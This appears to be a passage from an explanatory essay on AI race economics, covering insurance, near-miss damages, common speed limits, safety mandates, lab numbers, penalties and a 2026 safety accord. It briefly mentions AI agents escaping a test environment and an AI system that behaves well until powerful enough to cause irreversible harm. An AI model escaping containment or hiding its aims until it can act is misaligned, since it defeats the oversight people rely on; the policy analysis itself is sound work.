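**Compulsory insurance** is another way to collect money before a disaster. In an earlier example, a firm accepted a gamble with a 2 percent chance of doing 10,000 in damage because bankruptcy would spare it most of the bill. If the firm had to insure itself in full, the premium would be at least 200, more than the prize of 100, and it would refuse the gamble.

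This works only if the insurer can pay and can judge the risk. If no insurer will cover more than 1,000, the premium falls to about 20 and the firm gambles again. If insurers can't tell a careful lab from a careless one, they must charge both the same, and neither can lower its premium by being careful. An insurer also has no reason to charge for a disaster that would leave nobody to make a claim.

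*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should itself lead AI firms to prevent many kinds of accident, since safety work is often hard to separate from improving the product. It argues that firms neglect catastrophic risks more, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Insurance is therefore most needed for catastrophic losses, which are the hardest for insurers to cover.

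Courts could also award extra damages for near misses, accidents that people survive but that could have been far worse. Suppose a careless practice has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 1,000,000 and leaves no courts to award damages. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 1,000. If the same practice has a 5 percent chance of causing a survivable accident, extra damages of 20,000 per accident would make the lab's expected payment equal to that harm.

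Such damages might apply to accidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026. But a court would have to estimate how often similar accidents become catastrophes. If survivable accidents happened only 0.5 percent of the time, the extra damages would have to be 200,000, which a lab might be unable to pay. Large damages also give labs a reason to hide accidents, which they are often the first to know about.

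Tan thinks liability for smaller disasters would also deter the largest ones, because a lab can't tell beforehand how bad a failure will be. That is plausible when small and large failures share a cause, such as poor control of a model. It is less convincing for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do irreversible harm, since it would cause no smaller disasters first.

### One careful lab or a common rule

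A common rule limits speed directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone collecting money after a disaster. Gan compares such a rule with restraint by just one of three labs. In the comparison, each lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Computing power a slower lab spends on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance of catastrophe if all three slow |
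|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% (the coordinated pace) | 57% | 6% |

A lab that slows to the coordinated pace removes nearly all of its own third of the hazard. That alone would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61 percent. Its two rivals also slow, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, because each now has only one serious opponent, so it is more likely to win and has more to lose in a catastrophe. Their slowing brings the chance down to 57 percent.

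Rivals don't always respond this way. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that binding commitments can make rivals more cautious. A lab considering such a commitment would therefore need to know how much its rivals could gain from its restraint.

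In Gan's model, a common rule needs enforcement because a voluntary promise by all three labs wouldn't last. The hurdle for a lab acting in its own interest is 33 times as high as the hurdle under the common rule, so each lab would gain by speeding up again.

A common limit also needs to cover every lab that matters. If two of the three labs kept to the coordinated pace and the third stayed at full speed, perhaps because it was in another country, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 40 percent.

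Monitoring helps labs trust a common rule, but it can also make them rush. Tan warns that if inspections show that a rival is about to deploy, a lab that expects to lose everything may release an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize sharing.

### Why labs offset extra safety work

A government might find it easier to require more safety work than to limit speed. Gan considers a rule that requires every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent. Gan's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent if the labs kept the same pace of capability research. In equilibrium, when the labs adjust their pace, it falls only to 53.6 percent.

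The labs cancel about a quarter of the gain by going faster. Because more safety research is already under way, an extra month of delay removes less danger, while the prize for being early is unchanged. Labs therefore have less reason to wait, and they raise the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. A common rule on speed, combined with the same safety requirement, would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent.

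Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it taught researchers 25 percent more, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent with labs working at the same pace. Because labs would speed up, it would fall only to 66 percent.

The size of this offset is uncertain, but it would probably be smaller for real labs than in the model. A lab in the model can spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety and 75 percent on capability research, leaving none for customers, because it cares only about its income at the end of the takeoff. A real lab needs revenue to pay for its chips. Even with the offset in the model, the safety requirement makes everyone considerably safer.

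An audit may not increase safety work nearly this much. It might find that a lab's existing controls are adequate, or that the lab has the right documents. The 53.6 percent figure therefore shows what a very demanding safety rule could achieve, but is weak evidence of the likely effect of an ordinary audit.

### Would fewer labs be safer?

With fewer labs, each one takes into account more of the hazard it creates and has fewer rivals to overtake. In Gan's model, two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three labs, those figures rise to 50 percent and 75 percent, and with four or five, to 95 percent and 81 percent. A single lab would choose the same pace that a common rule would set.

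These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, adding teams can lower the risk.

The results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also favour consolidation, but they imply that limits on computing power can backfire when there are only a few firms, because a firm with fewer resources has less to spend on safety as well as on speed.

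Dziuda told the University of Chicago Harris School that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

A government could also enter the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome and make private labs more cautious. Suppose a race between two fast private labs carries a 30 percent chance of disaster. A public lab then joins, wins one race in five, and causes no disaster when it wins. If the private labs don't change how they work, the overall chance falls to 24 percent. If they respond by cutting safety until a private win carries a 37.5 percent chance of disaster, the overall chance returns to 30 percent.

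This example assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous. If the losing labs deploy their systems too, a careful winner protects the public much less. A public lab would also have to stay careful when politicians feared that a foreign rival was ahead.

Reducing the number of labs may raise prices for customers, and it deprives society of independent attempts at a difficult problem. In the earlier example of gambles that score 13 or 3, going from three labs to two lowers the expected best score from 11.75 to 10.5. A single lab with the only very capable AI might also gain so much economic and political power that no government could control it. A model that measures only speed and the chance of catastrophe omits that danger.

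Competition law is another obstacle to common limits, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. Gan notes that US guidance applies a "rule of reason" to some joint research and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan suggests treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. If a law set the limits, labs wouldn't need to agree on them privately.

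### When penalties go too far

Penalties for unsafe work can also slow useful research. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) study this in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, which extends the model in *To regulate or not*. In that model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Unsafe developers are s times as fast as safe ones, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their own earnings.

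If everyone is unsafe, they finish s times as fast but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − p. Being safe is therefore better for the group when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

Unsafe development still tends to spread until p reaches 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. If s is 1.5, that limit is 78 percent. Developers then need a push towards safety only when p is between 33 and 78 percent, because below that range the group does better by going fast, and above it developers choose safety anyway.

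Han and colleagues then let careful developers punish reckless ones. A careful developer might report a reckless rival to the authorities or refuse to work with it, which slows the rival but also somewhat slows the punisher. Between the two limits, punishment makes unsafe development less common. Even a punishment that stops both developers can work, because a reckless developer then earns nothing against a punisher, while punishers do well against each other.

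The same power to slow a rival does harm when the risk of disaster is low. Suppose a careful developer can cut a reckless rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 while lowering its own only from 1 to 0.9. The careful developer then wins the race whatever the risk, so caution spreads. That is a large improvement if the risk is 60 percent, but at 10 percent a group of fast developers would have earned 35 percent more than a group of careful ones (1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35).

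Careful developers can reward each other with help to go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Unlike penalties, such rewards don't hold back fast development where the risk is low, but they usually do less to reduce unsafe development between the two limits. Han and colleagues therefore recommend penalties when the risk is known to be high, and rewards when it is unknown.

That advice fits much less well when a disaster would harm the public. If a disaster also does outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, the risk range in which fast development is best for everyone ends at 3.3 percent instead of 33 percent. Excessive caution would still do some harm, but leaving a 10 percent risk unpunished would be a far bigger mistake.

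Another possibility is to punish only developers that break a promise to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers that either work independently or sign a binding agreement and face penalties if they break it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares this with penalties for any unsafe developer, whether or not it signed. Both approaches reduce unsafe development where it hurts the group, but only the broader penalties also suppress useful speed where the risk is low.

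This presumably works because developers sign when they would gain from mutual restraint and otherwise don't, but it gives them no reason to sign an agreement that would benefit only outsiders. A government worried about harm to the public would therefore need to bind developers that refuse to sign.

Regulators may need to target only a few developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a network where a few developers have many more connections than the rest. This makes unsafe development less common even without regulation, and influencing a few well-connected developers can change how the others behave. The simulations have at least 100 developers, so the result is more relevant to the wider AI industry than to a race between three or four frontier labs.

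### What current measures change

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, mostly affects safety effort. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

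The Accord doesn't change the prize or limit speed, so Gan finds that it wouldn't slow the race, although its audits could reduce the danger by improving safety work. Even if the same commitments were legally binding, each lab could still go as fast as it liked.

The Accord also has no penalties, unlike the agreements in the models of voluntary commitments. A lab that breaks its promise may damage its reputation, but only if somebody finds out, and the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

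The auditors could still make stronger measures possible. Tan's deposit scheme needs someone independent to certify that a system is safe, and a common rule on speed needs inspectors that rivals trust. The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns.

Amodei's proposed legislation would affect speed more directly. It would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the wait applied to every lab, a lab could no longer gain 20 days on its rivals by cutting its tests from 30 days to 10.

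Gan's formula for a pause gives a rough upper limit on the benefit of one such wait. If every lab stopped all capability research for 60 days at the start of the takeoff, while safety research continued and computing power stopped growing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 69 percent. A 90-day stop would lower it to about 66 percent. Waiting before each of several generations of models would lower it further.

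The proposed wait would achieve less than a complete stop, because labs could continue their research with people and older models. Labs would also have the same reason to hurry before and after each wait, since a lab that started its wait a month earlier would finish a month earlier. The wait would restrain only the labs covered by the law.
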